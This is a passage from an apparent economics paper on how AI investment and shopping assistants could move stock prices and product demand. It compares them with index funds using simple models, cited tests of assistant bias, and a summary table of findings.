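An assistant that puts 19% of a portfolio into a company that makes up 6% of the market would raise demand for that company's stock by 6.5%. At a multiplier of 2.5, the price would rise about 16%. A company missing from the list would lose 3% of its demand, and its price would fall by about 7.5%. This is the extreme case, because it assumes that everybody follows the same list, but it shows why a small amount of delegated money could matter if it went into individual stocks.

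If most savers ask AI assistants general questions and get advice to buy diversified funds, the index-fund findings carry over almost unchanged, because the money ends up in index funds.

In shops, a neutral assistant would pick each product as often as people already buy it. Suppose shoppers split 40%, 30% and 30% between three kettles, and an assistant that makes 30% of the purchases always picks the most popular one. That kettle's share rises from 40% to 58%, and the others fall to 21% each. An assistant can also favour a product for reasons unrelated to the product itself. In the shelf tests by Kim, Baek and Lee, GPT-6 Luna's odds of choosing a product were nearly nine times higher when it was labelled A than when it had an average letter.

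### Size and fame

Jiang and colleagues argue that index money raises the largest companies' prices the most. Their mechanism requires only buyers who want a giant company's shares and don't sell when they become expensive, whether or not those buyers are index funds. In their model, savers who buy famous names on a chatbot's advice and hold on would count as noise traders. The model's largest price rises come when index money flows into giants that noise traders already favour. If the model is right, assistants' stock lists and index funds would strengthen each other's effects on prices.

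A company's index weight rises automatically with its share price, but an assistant's tendency to favor famous companies comes from text, including what the model learned in training and what it finds when it searches. *Fin-Bias* (2026) tested the effect of text by giving models analysts' reports on companies and asking the models for their own investment ratings. Including the analyst's rating made the models' ratings agree with the analysts' much more closely, and many models had average agreement scores above 90%.

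A company's place in an assistant's recommendations therefore depends on what people write about it. Good news can bring it more buyers, but a run of downgrades might remove it from the list. An index fund would keep holding it. The bias could also disappear if developers trained a new model differently.

The same evidence is relevant to how much information share prices contain. Unlike index funds, assistants can read every public report, so they might help prices reflect public news quickly. But if they mostly repeat analysts' ratings, they add little information, and users who rely on them may stop looking for things nobody has written down, such as an empty shop. Prices could then still reflect public news but less of what investors see for themselves.

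### Who corrects the mistakes

When followers of Felices y Forrados moved Chilean share prices, other investors traded against them, and the effect was gone in three weeks. If assistants push a share price too high, other investors should likewise correct part of the error.

Assistants that are good at spotting mispricing create a less obvious problem, because they leave other investors with less to gain from watching prices. In the table with κ, when assistants react twice as strongly as their users did, other investors' elasticity falls from 1 to 0.71. If a faulty update then makes the assistants ignore prices, the market's elasticity is only 0.7 × 0.71, or about 0.5, until other investors adjust, and the price multiplier jumps from 2.3 to 5. It would have reached only 3.6 if other investors' elasticity had stayed at 1. Nobody knows how quickly investors would adjust, because the estimate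 of χ comes from comparing holdings of different stocks, not from watching investors respond to a sudden change.

Assistants can fail in this way without a faulty update. When Ross and colleagues gave every trader additional commentary claiming that the asset was worth 25% to 30% less than the estimate, the AI traders sold when they should have bought. With only AI traders in the market, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as with only random traders.

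Shops have no close equivalent to short selling, so nobody can profit by betting that an assistant's favourite kettle is overrated. A rival can cut its price, which helps if the assistant's κ is high, or rewrite its listing to suit the assistant. Rewriting the listing may make the assistant's choices worse, because the seller profits from the assistant's biases instead of correcting them.

Sellers also take back some of the buyers' gains, as the rental companies did in the simulation by Huang and Xiao. The amount isn't settled, because rental rates were still changing by about $2 between periods when the simulation ended. Seller behaviour mattered more than anything the assistants did. When pricing software set the fees, they disappeared after assistants arrived, and people without assistants benefited too.

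Assistants might also put pressure on sellers, which index funds can't do in the same way. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Ichihashi and Smolin in which an AI deliberately biases its recommendations to push down a monopolist's price. In another, by Dai and Koh, assistants' mistakes change demand and so lower prices, and consumers can be better off despite the mistakes. These results are theoretical, but they show that an imperfect assistant may still help its users.

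### How quickly the choices change

S&P 500 index funds bought an average of 0.05% of the index per quarter in the period that Jiang and colleagues studied. Suppose 3% of the market's money follows one AI assistant's advice, and an update cuts one company's recommended weight from 19% to 10%. If the company makes up 6% of the market and every user adjusts their whole portfolio, they sell 4.5% of its shares. That is 90 times what the index funds bought in an average quarter, and it could happen within days.

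The drop in demand would be much smaller if the advice affected only new savings. A saver with $50,000 who adds $500 a month would redirect only 1% as much money in the first month. Users would then cut their demand by 0.045% of the company's shares, about as much as the index funds bought in an average quarter. So an update's effect on share prices depends greatly on whether assistants advise people about their existing holdings.

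How much prices move also depends on how long other investors expect the change to last. If they think the next update will reverse it, they have good reason to buy what the assistant's users sell, and the price should move less. Evidence from Chile suggests that this protection can be weak. Prices there moved about as much as the estimates for lasting purchases imply, even though the effect faded within weeks.

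Shopping has no existing holdings to limit the effect of a change. Every purchase is new, so an update like the one to Gemini 2.5 Flash can affect all of an assistant's delegated purchases from the day the update takes effect.

Economists measured most effects of index funds during decades of gradual buying, so their findings probably understate the sudden swings that assistants could cause. An assistant that rarely changed its advice, or kept each user's portfolio at a fixed mix, would avoid much of the problem.

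### Finding by finding

In the table, "measured" means the verdict comes from data or from tests of AI models, "modelled" means it comes from equations or simulated markets, and "inferred" means it follows from comparing the conditions without a direct test.

| Finding about index funds | Condition it needs | AI assistants and stocks | AI assistants and goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand for a typical stock became 11% less elastic | Delegated money reacts to prices less than its owners did | Could go either way (modelled) | Depends on the model and the prompt (measured in tests) |
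| Buying 1% of a company raises its price by about 2.5% | Supply is nearly fixed | Carries over (inferred) | Mostly fails, and sales change instead (modelled) |
| Switching to a broad index can leave prices unchanged | Delegated holdings match the market | Holds for broad funds, fails for short stock lists (modelled) | Fails if assistants favour a few products (inferred) |
| Inflows raise the largest companies' prices the most | Buyers want giants and don't sell as prices rise | Likely for stock lists, while the preference lasts (inferred) | Popular products may gain through reviews, but not automatically (modelled) |
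| Other investors replace about two-thirds of the lost response to prices | Outsiders profit by correcting mistakes | Carries over, but they also relax if assistants are alert (modelled) | Fails, because sellers may exploit mistakes (modelled) |
| Trading in ETFs adds short-lived volatility | Many people trade at once without real news | Plausible, since volatility fell during ChatGPT outages (measured in one study) | Sales may swing after updates (measured in a simulated shop) |
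| Prices contain less information before earnings announcements | Fewer people do research | Unclear, since assistants read public news but may replace private research (inferred) | No close equivalent (inferred) |
| Effects build up slowly over years | Holdings rarely change | Fails if updates apply to existing portfolios (inferred) | Fails, because updates affect every new delegated purchase (inferred) |
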